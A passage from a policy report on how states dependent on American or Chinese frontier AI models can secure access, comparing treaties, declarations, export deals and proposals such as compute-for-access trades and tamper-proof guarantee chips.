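| Duplicates and withdrawn entries | 2,073 |
| Unique, validated flaws | 5,276 |
| Validated flaws not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

About 4% of the validated flaws, and 0.6% of all the possible ones, had a recorded fix after seven months. The register may understate the benefit, because members don't have to announce repairs to their own private software. Still, between Garrity's September and November analyses, Anthropic added 4,613 entries and marked only 15 flaws as fixed.

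Human labour limits how quickly flaws can be reported and repaired. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws. Maintainers then have to check the reports and write the repairs. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not security flaws and six were confirmed flaws of low severity.

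This is much worse than the 95% that maintainers confirmed in the European review, but both results can be right. Experts have searched curl for years, so it may have few serious flaws left, and the European teams may have discarded more weak findings before contacting anyone. A dependent state should therefore be cautious about applying either rate to its own software.

A security fix protects users only after they install it. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports ENISA's finding that 45% of the IT service providers it surveyed took more than three months to apply critical fixes. Attackers are often faster. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) cites VulnCheck data showing that, for flaws exploited in the first half of 2026, the median time between publication and the first confirmed attack was 80 days, down from 120 a year earlier. A government that gets a better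 model but whose suppliers still install fixes slowly may learn of more flaws without closing them in time.

Garrity also traced 1,061 published flaws from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on only 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for flaws in general. He takes the low number as a sign that the volume of findings is a poor measure of defenders' real risk. However, these data also count a flaw as unexploited when a defender repairs it before anyone exploits it, which is the result defenders want. Google's findings suggest that the flaws are not trivial. Half of those discovered by AI let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

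### The missing comparisons

An ally's gain from a patron's model depends on what the ally could have done without it. None of the results above compares the frontier models with an open-weight model on the same software. If the models in the European review found 84 real flaws and an open-weight model would have found 60 of them, access added 24. The gain would fall to four if the open-weight model would have found 80.

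ENISA and CERT-EU could measure fairly cheaply how much protection the EU would lose in another cut-off like the one in June. They could run an open-weight model on the same 27 projects, with the same budget and human help, and ask maintainers to judge the findings without knowing which model produced them.

European institutions already expect weaker models to be useful, though the statements cited here are not test results. A Council of the EU document states that available models, including open ones, can already improve the EU's cyber resilience, while companies outside the EU develop most of the frontier capabilities. In July, ENISA (2026) expected that open-weight models might match the then-current frontier models within 9 to 12 months.

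Evidence about attacks is harder to collect. Markovic reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds while access to frontier models was spreading. This does not prove that access failed, because attackers also have AI and there might have been even more attacks without the repairs.

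A direct test would compare agencies that received a model early with similar ones that received it later. If serious break-ins averaged four a year at an agency without the model and three at one with it, researchers would need roughly 55 agencies in each group for a full year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. An agency with a good model may also appear less secure because it discovers break-ins that it would previously have missed.

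### The patron's own use in war

The United States has used frontier AI much more broadly than its allies have, especially in its war with Iran. It also rejected Anthropic's limits on military use, whereas allies in Daybreak keep to the purposes OpenAI permits. NATO's Maven is the closest allied counterpart to the American military systems, but NATO's tokens and ENISA's repairs involve a different kind of work.

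The war is evidence that a patron will trust frontier AI in combat. It is weaker evidence that the AI was decisive, because American forces also had better aircraft, missiles and satellites than Iran, and the AI's contribution is difficult to separate from theirs. The war also did not test whether the patron would use these systems to defend an ally if doing so would seriously harm the patron. The immediate effect on South Korea was the loss of some American missile-defence interceptors.

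Of the three forms of reliance, the evidence from 2026 supports direct use, mainly to search for flaws, by agencies with enough skilled people to check and repair what the models find. The case for AI-equipped protection still depends mostly on what allies believe about American forces in general.

The gain with the least evidence is deterrence from an AI-backed threat. Iranian drones damaged data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March, although both countries are American partners and the United States had a large lead in AI. Iran was already at war with the United States by then and had less to fear from further punishment, so the attacks do not show whether such a threat could restrain a government that is still at peace.

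## What rights existing agreements give partners

The main American texts on sharing AI with allies promise cooperation, but none gives a partner a right to keep using a model. The firmest commitments an ally can cite are in defence treaties the United States signed between 1949 and 1960.

An agreement's wording usually shows how far it binds a government. In a treaty, the parties say they "shall" or "will" do something, and then ratify it. In a political declaration they "endeavour", "seek" or "intend" to do it, and a government that does nothing breaks no law. If Washington refuses a partner access to a model, the partner cannot enforce a declaration in court. A declaration can still have some effect, because governments dislike being seen to ignore what they have signed.

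### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its declaration at the start (the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel), and 25 had signed by August 2026. India signed in February 2026 and the Philippines in April (Asia Society, 2026). The European Commission signed for the EU in June.

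The Pax Silica declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints in full, addresses access in one sentence, which says the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. They also list "frontier foundation models" among the technologies on which they hope to cooperate, so the sentence seems to cover models like Mythos. But the signatories promise only to try, and they do not define a trusted partner or say that signing makes a state one. AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* describes the declaration as non-binding.

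The Carnegie Endowment sees this sentence as a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule would have required licences to export advanced chips, and the weights of the strongest closed models, to most of the world, with much easier terms for 18 close allies. Pax Silica has no licensing requirements. The old rule was stricter, but it had legal force and named the favoured countries, so an ally could check which terms applied to it. That certainty would not have been worth much, since the Trump administration unilaterally rescinded the rule in May 2025.

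A second version of the declaration, the Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration*, has softer wording. Its signatories want to reduce "excessive" dependencies, where the original had "coercive" ones. It also omits the original's references to "countries or entities of concern" and its tribute to President Trump. Some governments apparently wanted a text less openly aimed at China and got one. The sentence about access is unchanged, so any government that asked for a firmer promise of access did not get it.

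The second Pax Silica summit took place in Washington on 25 June 2026, while the June directive still barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That day 35 countries signed a separate statement on "AI opportunity", which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories "intend to work together" on several aims, including expanding access to AI computing power. The statement does not mention keeping access that a partner already has.

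The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports how American officials reconciled the two events. A State Department representative said that American dominance in technology was compatible with protecting critical technologies, and that the coalition was built on that understanding. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, said Washington had carefully managed the release of its most advanced models to keep friends and partners from being attacked. On this reading, the United States can cut off its partners for their own safety without departing from what it signed.

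### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) includes the text. The declaration refers throughout to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, which some participants take to mean artificial intelligence, according to a footnote. Anews reported that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later.

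Most of the declaration concerns protection. The signatories define two things they want to safeguard together. *Sensitive technologies* include software and knowledge whose theft would give a hostile actor a meaningful military advantage, or whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could seriously endanger the participants. *Critical infrastructure* includes the ports, power supplies, networks and digital platforms on which AI supply chains depend. The signatories mention access only in the preamble, where they recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies".

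The first definition would suit a government that wanted to restrict a model. Fear of misuse motivated the June directive, and the word "misuse" now appears in a text that nine partners have signed. A partner could cite the second definition against a restriction, arguing that a sudden cut-off disrupts a digital system on which its essential services depend. That would be a fair political argument, but the signatories have not promised to refrain from causing such disruption.

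The signatories resolved to set up working groups, and of the five proposed, the one on security and resilience would be the natural place to discuss withdrawals. If it meets regularly and American officials bring their plans to it, partners could gain some consultation in practice. The signatories have not yet published rules on how often the groups meet or what members must disclose to them.

Israel's government has described the declaration more ambitiously. The head of its AI directorate called the idea behind it "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which countries protect their technology together while depending less on outside suppliers, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. These two aims conflict for a state that defends itself with an American model.

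*Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) argues that Pax Silica gives middle powers influence because the United States needs allies' minerals, chip factories and equipment to build advanced military AI. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips require. Ariga suggests that allies could attach conditions to their cooperation.

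The Netherlands' ability to stop sales of ASML's machines is probably the best bargaining position any dependent state has, but it works slowly. Stopping sales would hurt American companies over months and years, and it would also hurt ASML. The June cut-off, by contrast, took effect the same day. The Dutch threat is therefore more useful while governments are negotiating terms than on the day a service stops.

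### Export packages and bilateral deals

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an AI export programme. Groups of American companies propose complete packages (chips, cloud services, models, security and applications) to sell to foreign customers, and the government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and finance. The order requires every package to comply with American export controls. A buyer therefore gets whatever access its contract provides, but the Commerce Department can still impose a new licence requirement later.

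Ariga compares such packages with the F-35 and warns that they tie the buyer to American maintenance, updates and proprietary parts. She notes that the Pentagon wants frontier models in military use within 30 days of public release. Foreign customers have no such timetable, and the EU's cybersecurity agency waited about three months for Mythos 5.

Britain signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States in September 2025, and Japan and South Korea signed similar ones the next month. All three are memoranda, which governments generally use when they do not want legal obligations. They encourage joint research and trade in AI, and cooperation between the countries' AI testing institutes. The cooperation between institutes is the closest the deals come to a right to information. About a year after Britain signed its deal, news broke that the White House had asked developers to delay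 sending new models to Britain's institute.

The British deal also shows how an unrelated dispute can disrupt cooperation on technology. The two governments had made the deal conditional on progress in their wider trade negotiations. In December 2025 the United States reportedly suspended it over Britain's positions on matters such as food standards and taxes on digital companies. Britain could not separate its access to technology from the question of opening its market to American farmers.

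The Gulf states bargained mostly for hardware. Under the AI Acceleration Partnership of May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States planned a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, the Emirates promised to align their national security rules with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those in the Emirates. Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership that November. The US Commerce Department then authorised one company in each country, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips.

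That is about 120 times the 288 chips in the earlier estimate of what a government's security work might need. Delivered chips are also harder to withdraw than a service, and their owner can run an open-weight model on them. The Gulf states may therefore be better protected against a cut-off than Britain or Japan would be under their memoranda, although they are far less close to Washington. The protection is incomplete because the licences come with security conditions, later chips need new licences, and the sites are within range of Iranian drones. After the strikes of March 2026, Helberg praised the Emirates' courage and said the partnership was "even more meaningful", The National reported. He offered political support but did not mention a duty to defend the data centres or replace lost capacity.

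### AUKUS

Australia, Britain and the United States formed AUKUS in 2021. The pact will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and also covers other advanced technology, including AI. In one early project, the three countries used shared algorithms on their patrol aircraft to process data from sonar buoys. Partners in such a project know how the software works and can keep using it, but it is a narrow tool, very different from a frontier model.

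AUKUS also changed American export law, a benefit more concrete than what most partners have obtained. In 2024 the Commerce Department dropped most of its licence requirements for Australia and Britain. The State Department let approved companies and agencies in the three countries exchange many defence goods without a licence, though some listed technologies are excluded. Australia had to tighten its own export controls to qualify.

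Australia's exemptions from general US export rules did not help it in June 2026. The exemptions let an American supplier export without asking permission, but they do not oblige it to supply anything, and the June letter created a new requirement. Such exemptions give little security if the patron can quickly write a special rule for a single company.

The submarine part of AUKUS shows that a formal right to notice is possible. Under the 2024 agreement on naval nuclear propulsion, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each withdraw, but only with at least a year's written notice. They accepted this for a programme that will run for decades, in which a sudden withdrawal would waste enormous sums. A patron would be much less willing to give a year's notice before withdrawing an AI model, since the model might be obsolete by then. Thirty days would be easier to defend and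 would still be long enough to move most work to a fallback.

### The trusted-partner list

The Trump administration also uses "trusted partner" in a narrower sense than it does for the allies of Pax Silica. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a programme that lets companies use the most advanced models before the public can. American companies are eager to join, and people outside the administration are confused about how the programme works.

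Outsiders' knowledge comes from particular cases. The late June exemption, for example, admitted foreigners only as employees of listed American organisations. CNBC's sources say the administration approves the recipients of restricted models, but the White House denies it. According to Business Standard, recipients of Mythos 5 have to accept much stricter limits on how they use it.

There is no known application form, list of criteria or appeal process for a foreign government seeking access. In practice, the government approaches the developer, which decides whether to admit it to a programme such as Glasswing or Daybreak and may then have to satisfy the US government. Britain reportedly regained early access for its testers within weeks by lobbying the White House. Larger or closer allies will generally do better under such a system.

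Signing Pax Silica does not put a state on the list. Australia and Britain were among the first seven signatories, and both lost access to American models within a year. A foreign company is in an even weaker position because it needs its own government to plead for it. At least for favoured partners, the arrangement does have an advantage over a published list with fixed criteria, because officials can add a name within days during an emergency.

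### What NATO's treaty covers

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 is binding, and its Article 4 requires members to consult whenever any of them thinks a member's territory, political independence or security is threatened. Poland invoked Article 4 in September 2025 after Russian drones entered its airspace.

Article 4 does not require the threat to come from outside the alliance. If a European member lost an American model that its power grid's defence depended on, it could therefore ask for consultations, and the United States would have to take part. This is a firmer right to be heard than any in the new AI texts. But the talks would begin after the service had stopped, and the United States could refuse to change anything. No ally is known to have requested such consultations during the June cut-off. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's work on cyber policy, said before the 2026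 summit that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they disagree, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*.

In Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO members agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America is an attack on all, and each promises to assist with "such action as it deems necessary". In 2014 they declared that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, and in 2021 they added that a series of smaller cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. They decide by consensus, case by case, whether to invoke it.

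NATO allies judge an attack by how much harm it does, so using AI gives an attacker no legal advantage. If an AI agent shut down a country's hospitals and people died, the allies would ask the same questions as if human hackers had done it. The attacker also doesn't have to be a state. The allies have invoked Article 5 only once, after al-Qaeda's attacks of September 2001.

The threshold for invoking Article 5 is high, however. In 2022 hackers working for Iran disabled many of the Albanian government's online services. Albania, a NATO member, considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it, and its allies condemned the attack and sent experts. Most of the intrusions that AI makes easier are milder than this. An ally that suffered one would get only sympathy, technical help and perhaps sanctions against the culprit.

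Article 5 commits allies to help protect each other, but it does not entitle them to each other's AI models. If a rival used AI to cut off Estonia's electricity for a week and the allies invoked Article 5, the United States would have to assist in some way. It could choose to send engineers, impose sanctions, bomb the attackers' base or give Estonia its best cyber model, but Estonia could not insist on the model. The United States would also not have breached Article 5 if it had withdrawn that model from Estonia a week before the attack.

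Estonia might have a stronger argument under Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which commits members to maintain their ability to resist attack through "self-help and mutual aid". Withholding the best available defence from a threatened ally is hard to reconcile with mutual aid. But the article does not specify any tool or amount of aid, and the United States could reply that keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands also helps its allies resist attack.

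American treaties in the Pacific are similar to NATO's. Japan and the United States agreed in 2019 that a cyberattack could in some circumstances count as an armed attack under their security treaty. Australia and the United States said in 2011 that they would consult if a cyberattack threatened the security of either. South Korea's 1953 treaty with the United States also provides for consultation, but only when one side believes an external armed attack threatens it, which is a narrower condition than the one in Article 4 of NATO's treaty. None of these treaties requires the United States to supply a particular technology.

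### The Ankara summit

NATO's leaders had a chance to address access at their Ankara summit on 7 and 8 July 2026, a week after the United States lifted the June controls. The Next Web reported that Senator Jeanne Shaheen said she would attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over AI. An official predicted that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber defence only briefly.

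In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), as quoted in English by Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO allies reaffirm commitment to Article 5 of Washington Treaty*, the leaders say they are building a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". They do not say in that passage whose models these are, who may withdraw them or what would happen then. They also describe NATO's deterrence as a mix of nuclear, conventional and missile-defence forces, complemented by space and cyber capabilities. Under this description, AI improves those forces but adds no separate threat or guarantee.

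A State Department spokesperson said around the same time that every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities". This statement and the leaders' declaration encourage allies to rely more on American AI before anyone has agreed on the terms. NATO has the Nuclear Planning Group for discussing American nuclear weapons, but it has no known equivalent where ministers discuss when the United States would use its AI for allies or withhold it.

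### China as a patron

China offers most partners AI without a military alliance. Its developers publish strong open-weight models, its companies sell data centres and telecommunications equipment, and its government runs training courses for officials from developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

The Chinese offer gives partners stronger rights of access to an existing model than anything in the American texts. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and modify the files. A ministry that has downloaded them has a working copy and legal permission to use it. It does not need advance notice of withdrawal for that copy, and it can examine the weights itself. But the licence comes without any warranty, and neither the company nor Beijing owes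 the ministry repairs, an explanation of how the model was trained or a successor.

The successor is now in some doubt. China's commerce ministry has met major technology companies to examine whether and how to restrict exports of their best models, according to press reports summarised in a Business Standard opinion column. Legal scholars have also discussed a law that could confine frontier systems to China or keep them from the public altogether. Beijing has already told Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, to get approval before accepting foreign venture capital.

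These are reports of deliberations, and China may decide to do nothing, since cheap open models have spread its influence abroad. If it did act, it could build on existing export controls. In 2020 it added some AI technologies, including the kind of recommendation software that TikTok uses, to its list of technologies that need permission for export. New limits would not affect copies already downloaded abroad, but states that planned to use Chinese models as a fallback would be left with an ageing one. Foreign customers who use the models through Chinese servers could lose access immediately.

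China's partners have less protection from defence treaties than America's partners do. China has only one mutual defence treaty, signed with North Korea in 1961, which requires each side to assist the other at once if a third state attacks it. Pakistan, which uses China's satellite navigation and buys many Chinese weapons, has no such guarantee. So in a crisis, China could cut off its AI and withhold military help from a partner like Pakistan without breaking a promise.

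Some Europeans already put the United States and China in the same category. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in early December that both had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Her remark covers more than AI models, since China has also limited exports of rare earths, but she concluded that Europe should invest where its dependence is most dangerous.

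### The agreements against the five rights

| Arrangement | Legal force | Access | Notice | Information | Consultation | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | None | An aim | None | None | None specified | None |
| San Francisco Declaration | Declares a common understanding | Mentioned in the preamble | None | None | Possible in working groups | None |
| AI export programme | American order, then private contracts | By purchase, under US export controls | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | None | None |
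| Deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea | Memoranda | An aim | None | Cooperation between testing institutes | General talks | None |
| Gulf partnerships | Export licences for chips | To chips, within the licences | None known | None known | General talks | None known |
| AUKUS | Treaty for submarines, US rules for other exports | Fewer licences, no duty to supply | One year for submarines | In joint projects | Among the three governments | None over US models |
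| Trusted-partner list | US government's discretion | Yes, while listed | None known | None known | None | None |
| North Atlantic Treaty | Binding | Only a general duty of mutual aid | None | None specific to AI | Yes, under Article 4 | Over NATO's joint decisions only |
| Chinese open-weight models | Developer's licence | To published versions | None for future versions | The weights themselves | None | None |

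No arrangement in the table requires a patron to keep a model running during a crisis or to respond with AI if someone attacks a partner. Article 5 permits such a response but leaves the choice to each ally. Private contracts may contain stronger terms on service, but they do not bind the US government, and those between developers and governments are mostly secret.

Vague wording has the advantage that a general aim also covers future models, whereas a treaty that guaranteed access to Mythos 5 might be out of date by the time it was ratified. Governments could also cover future models by fixing a procedure, as AUKUS did for its submarines. The procedure could be a period of notice or a duty to consult, and would apply to whatever model is current.

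In September, American and Chinese officials discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working when VOA (2026) described it in November. It would cover dangerous accidents and misunderstandings, and would not give China access to anything. US allies have many more ways to talk to Washington than China does, but no published agreement requires the United States to tell Australia promptly when an American company's AI agent breaks into an Australian government system.

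## Proposals for making dependence safer

Since no published agreement obliges a patron to keep a model running, analysts have proposed other ways to protect dependent states. Some proposals would strengthen the dependent state through better contracts, pooled capacity or control over something the patron needs. Others would restrict the patron through its own laws or the chips that run the model.

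### Buying frontier AI on better terms

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues that most states should import frontier AI instead of trying to build it. Attackers will have AI close to the frontier, because they can steal models, jailbreak them or download open-weight ones. If attack and defence are closely matched, a defender with a somewhat weaker model may lose.

Leicht thinks national developers such as France's Mistral can only follow the frontier at a distance. A government that has spent a few hundred million on a national model will be tempted to keep the project going year after year, and may push its own agencies to use the product. He jokes that French civil servants start every meeting by struggling for five minutes with a homegrown version of Zoom, and then make a phone call. The problem would be more serious for a cyber agency that had to defend itself with a second-rate model.

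Leicht distinguishes three risks for a state that imports AI, each with its own remedy.

| Risk | What the supplier does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | Raises prices or sells a weaker version | Data centres and software that work with several developers' models |
| Squeezed supply | Moves computing power to training or to customers at home | Suppliers in several countries, and some computing power at home |
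| Cut-off | Ends access | Secure data centres for the most sensitive work, and an allied developer such as Mistral as a fallback |

He wants governments to sign long-term framework agreements with developers. Each agreement would specify what the government receives and set minimum guarantees for contracts that the country's companies sign later. Ordinary subscriptions are too unstable for this, because young developers keep changing their prices and models, and customers can rarely enforce the terms.

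But a developer cannot guarantee access if its government may forbid it. Anthropic obeyed the June directive the same day, and a framework agreement would not have changed that. Leicht calls a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. The 18-day cut-off in June did not do that much damage, so a patron may be willing to impose short or partial cut-offs. Leicht's remedies are more convincing than his reassurance, because a second supplier and a fallback help no matter who orders the cut-off.

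Leicht also co-wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which argues from the seller's side for an American export programme aimed at treaty allies and important undecided states in the Global South. Officials would coordinate the exporting firms, diplomats would address worries about sovereignty, and public finance would make projects less risky. A seller that fears Chinese competition has reason to offer good terms now. However, the programme's declared aim is to embed American technology abroad before credible alternatives emerge, and a customer without alternatives is exposed to all three of Leicht's risks.

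He answers that poor terms would drive customers to build their own models, and American firms would lose sales. But he also claims that such projects are almost certain to fail, and if Washington agrees, it has little reason to fear them.

American officials have since added incentives. According to the Atlantic Council, the government's export programme will help partner countries' leading AI companies to combine their products with American technology. It also offers finance through the World Bank and American lenders, and a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps to help governments use AI in public services. These measures make American AI easier to buy, but a customer could still suddenly lose access to it.

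### Trading computing power for access

In a *compute-for-access* deal, a state offers a frontier developer land, electricity and quick permits for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the developer's models. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Developers do need more computing power; in April, the White House worried that Anthropic had too little to serve more users.

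A deal of this kind also gives the company a strong reason to lobby for the host country. For example, a company that has spent billions on data centres in Norway might ask the US government to exempt Norway from a ban.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats the United Arab Emirates as an example to follow. The Emirates were the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme to build giant data centres, and used their money, energy and location to get access to advanced models. Chatham House calls them "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

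The host's best threat is to cut power to the developer's data centres on its territory if it loses access to the model. Suppose the developer has 5% of its computing power there. Losing it would hurt, but the developer could build elsewhere. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites estimates that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. The threat would therefore lose much of its force within about a year. Cutting the power would also mainly hurt the developer, even though its government would have ordered the loss of access to the model.

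European states would enter this trade late if they relied on the sites they are now planning. Brookings expects the EU's first publicly supported AI "gigafactories" to start operating around mid-2028.

### Korean memory chips as a test of bargaining power

Leicht wants middle powers to aggressively use the industrial inputs they control. Brookings warns against using them to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation that dependent states want to avoid. Memory chips are a good test of who is right. AI chips need *high-bandwidth memory* to hold a model's weights, and two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it.

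Suppose Washington cut off South Korea's cyber agencies from American models, and Seoul considered stopping memory chip exports in response. Seoul could require export licences, much as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic. South Korean chipmakers would resist because they would lose some of their best customers. The embargo would also be incomplete, because the American company Micron makes memory chips too.

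The embargo would take time to affect American AI computing power, because the chips in existing data centres already contain their memory and would keep running. Suppose that computing power is growing by 6% a month, which doubles it in a year, and chip makers have enough memory in stock for two months. Even with no other supplier, growth would continue for two months before stopping. After six months, American capacity would be about 21% lower than it would otherwise have been. That loss is serious, but South Korea would have spent those six months without the model, and Samsung and SK Hynix would have lost sales from the first day.

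The United States could also retaliate. According to Brookings, it might attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose trade restrictions on semiconductors or use its security relationships as leverage. South Korea is especially vulnerable to security pressure because it relies on American nuclear protection. American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment that other countries produce with American technology, so Washington could make it harder for Korean factories to expand.

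An embargo might also work only once. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recounts that after Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own suppliers. After an embargo on memory chips, the United States would have a strong reason to pay Micron to expand.

Brookings therefore seems right about carrying out the threat, and Leicht about using the input in negotiations. South Korea could offer American buyers priority during a memory shortage in return for a guaranteed notice period before its agencies could be cut off. Chatham House recommends trades like this, in which a state exchanges a specialised capability for long-term access to models or computing power. It adds that governments should be able to block foreign takeovers of the companies that give them bargaining power. In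 its view, Britain made a major strategic mistake when it let Google buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014.

### Better terms, pooled capacity and faster adoption

A state that aligns with one AI power should at least practise what Chatham House calls *informed dependence*, which means knowing what it is giving up and getting, watching the risks and keeping a way out. Chatham House suggests a bilateral agreement that covers mutual obligations, access guarantees, data and when either side may suspend the arrangement. The state should also employ enough experts to evaluate the foreign systems itself. If it prefers to hedge between several suppliers, it should set money aside and agree on replacements before it needs them.

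The patron may refuse to guarantee access, and Chatham House admits that alignment is a bet on one power remaining willing and able to provide access. A written list of grounds for suspension would be easier to get because it restricts the patron less. Even if no court could enforce the list, the dependent state could use it to show at once that a cut-off broke the agreement. The dependent state can also hire experts and set money aside without anyone's permission.

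Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others pool what none of them can afford alone, including large training runs, computing power and testing. Members would get access in return for their contributions, and a supermajority would approve large spending so that no single member could dominate or block it. Its model is Airbus, which was a company with its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft and firm orders from its first customers. Gaia-X, an attempt to build a European cloud, instead had a standards association, little capital and nobody responsible for a product.

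Money is one obstacle. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national schemes could plausibly provide tens of billions.

Washington might also treat a pooled project as disloyal. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The likely target was a Chinese-led AI organisation founded in July with 29 members, but the wording is broad enough to cover a joint European and Asian project. It is unclear whether anyone sent the letter. Brookings advises members to prepare for American pressure by stockpiling chips, making their software easy to move between suppliers and keeping open-weight models as a fallback.

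Even a successful coalition would fill only part of the gap. Brookings wants it to concentrate on robots and industrial systems, where Europe and Asia have experience and data. That could give a state more control over the machinery in its power stations, but it would do less for a cyber agency that needs a frontier model to find unknown software flaws.

*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, written by three guest authors for RUSI, argues that using AI widely often matters at least as much as having a slightly better model. It proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada with a joint fund for defence AI, shared purchasing and standards, common testing, war games and staff exchanges. It concedes that some military tasks may require a model that is milliseconds faster than the enemy's.

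Leicht would object that small differences between models may decide who wins. The experience of 2026 supports RUSI's argument for flaws that are already known. ENISA found that many IT service providers take months to install critical fixes. A better model would not speed them up. Leicht's argument is stronger for unknown flaws that only the best models can find.

Liu, writing for Cambridge's Bennett School, goes further than the others and calls total self-reliance an illusion. Even China, the largest producer of raw silicon, relies on Germany and South Korea to purify about 69% of the silicon it uses. Supporters of national AI could reply that they do not need complete independence, and that South Korea reduced its reliance on Japanese chemicals after 2019, but making a chemical is much easier than building a frontier model.

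Liu prefers small coalitions in which each member supplies something the others need, so that none can easily coerce the rest. This works only if the members' contributions are about equally hard to replace, which would not be the case in a coalition that relied on an American model.

### The European Union's proposed law

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, nine days before the US government restricted Anthropic's models. The Act would introduce criteria other than price for public bodies that buy cloud and AI services. It was still a proposal in September, and Brookings doubted that the draft would change purchases much.

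Public purchasing could be a powerful tool because EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on services, works and supplies. Half a percent of that would equal all the public money on offer in the current gigafactory tender. Steady orders would also give European suppliers a reason to invest. Brookings therefore wants governments to commit a fixed share of their purchases in areas such as critical infrastructure, telecommunications and defence, and to let Japanese and South Korean firms compete for those orders.

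The Act would address dependence slowly. It might give Europe better suppliers of its own in five years, but it would not oblige an American company or its government to keep a service running next month. It could do more if buyers used the new criteria to reward suppliers that promise notice before withdrawing a service, let customers move their data easily, or install models on customers' own machines. Whether buyers can do so will depend on the final text.

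The French video software shows the danger of preferring local products. A hospital can probably accept a slightly worse tool for writing letters, but a cyber agency forced to use a much worse model would be easier to attack. Governments could avoid this by favouring European suppliers for routine work and exempting agencies that need the strongest models. International rules on public procurement also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, with exceptions for security.

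### Chips that would enforce a promise

A state that runs a model on the patron's servers can lose it at any time, while a patron that hands over the weights risks their theft or misuse. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a type of chip that might solve both problems. It would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case, along with a second chip called the *guarantee processor*.
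2. All data and instructions going in or out pass through the guarantee processor. It can encrypt them, and it can produce signed statements about what the AI chip has done.
3. The parties load agreed rules into the guarantee processor. It accepts new rules only with the cryptographic signatures of those entitled to approve them.
4. The developer encrypts the model's weights so that only certain sealed chips can decrypt them. The model runs on those chips, but the user cannot copy it or remove its safeguards.
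5. If someone tries to open the case, a separate circuit erases the secret keys. It can also blow tiny fuses that make the AI chip useless. Nobody can trigger this circuit from a distance.
6. At regular intervals, for example every three months, the owner has to install an update. Otherwise the guarantee processor blocks the AI chip.

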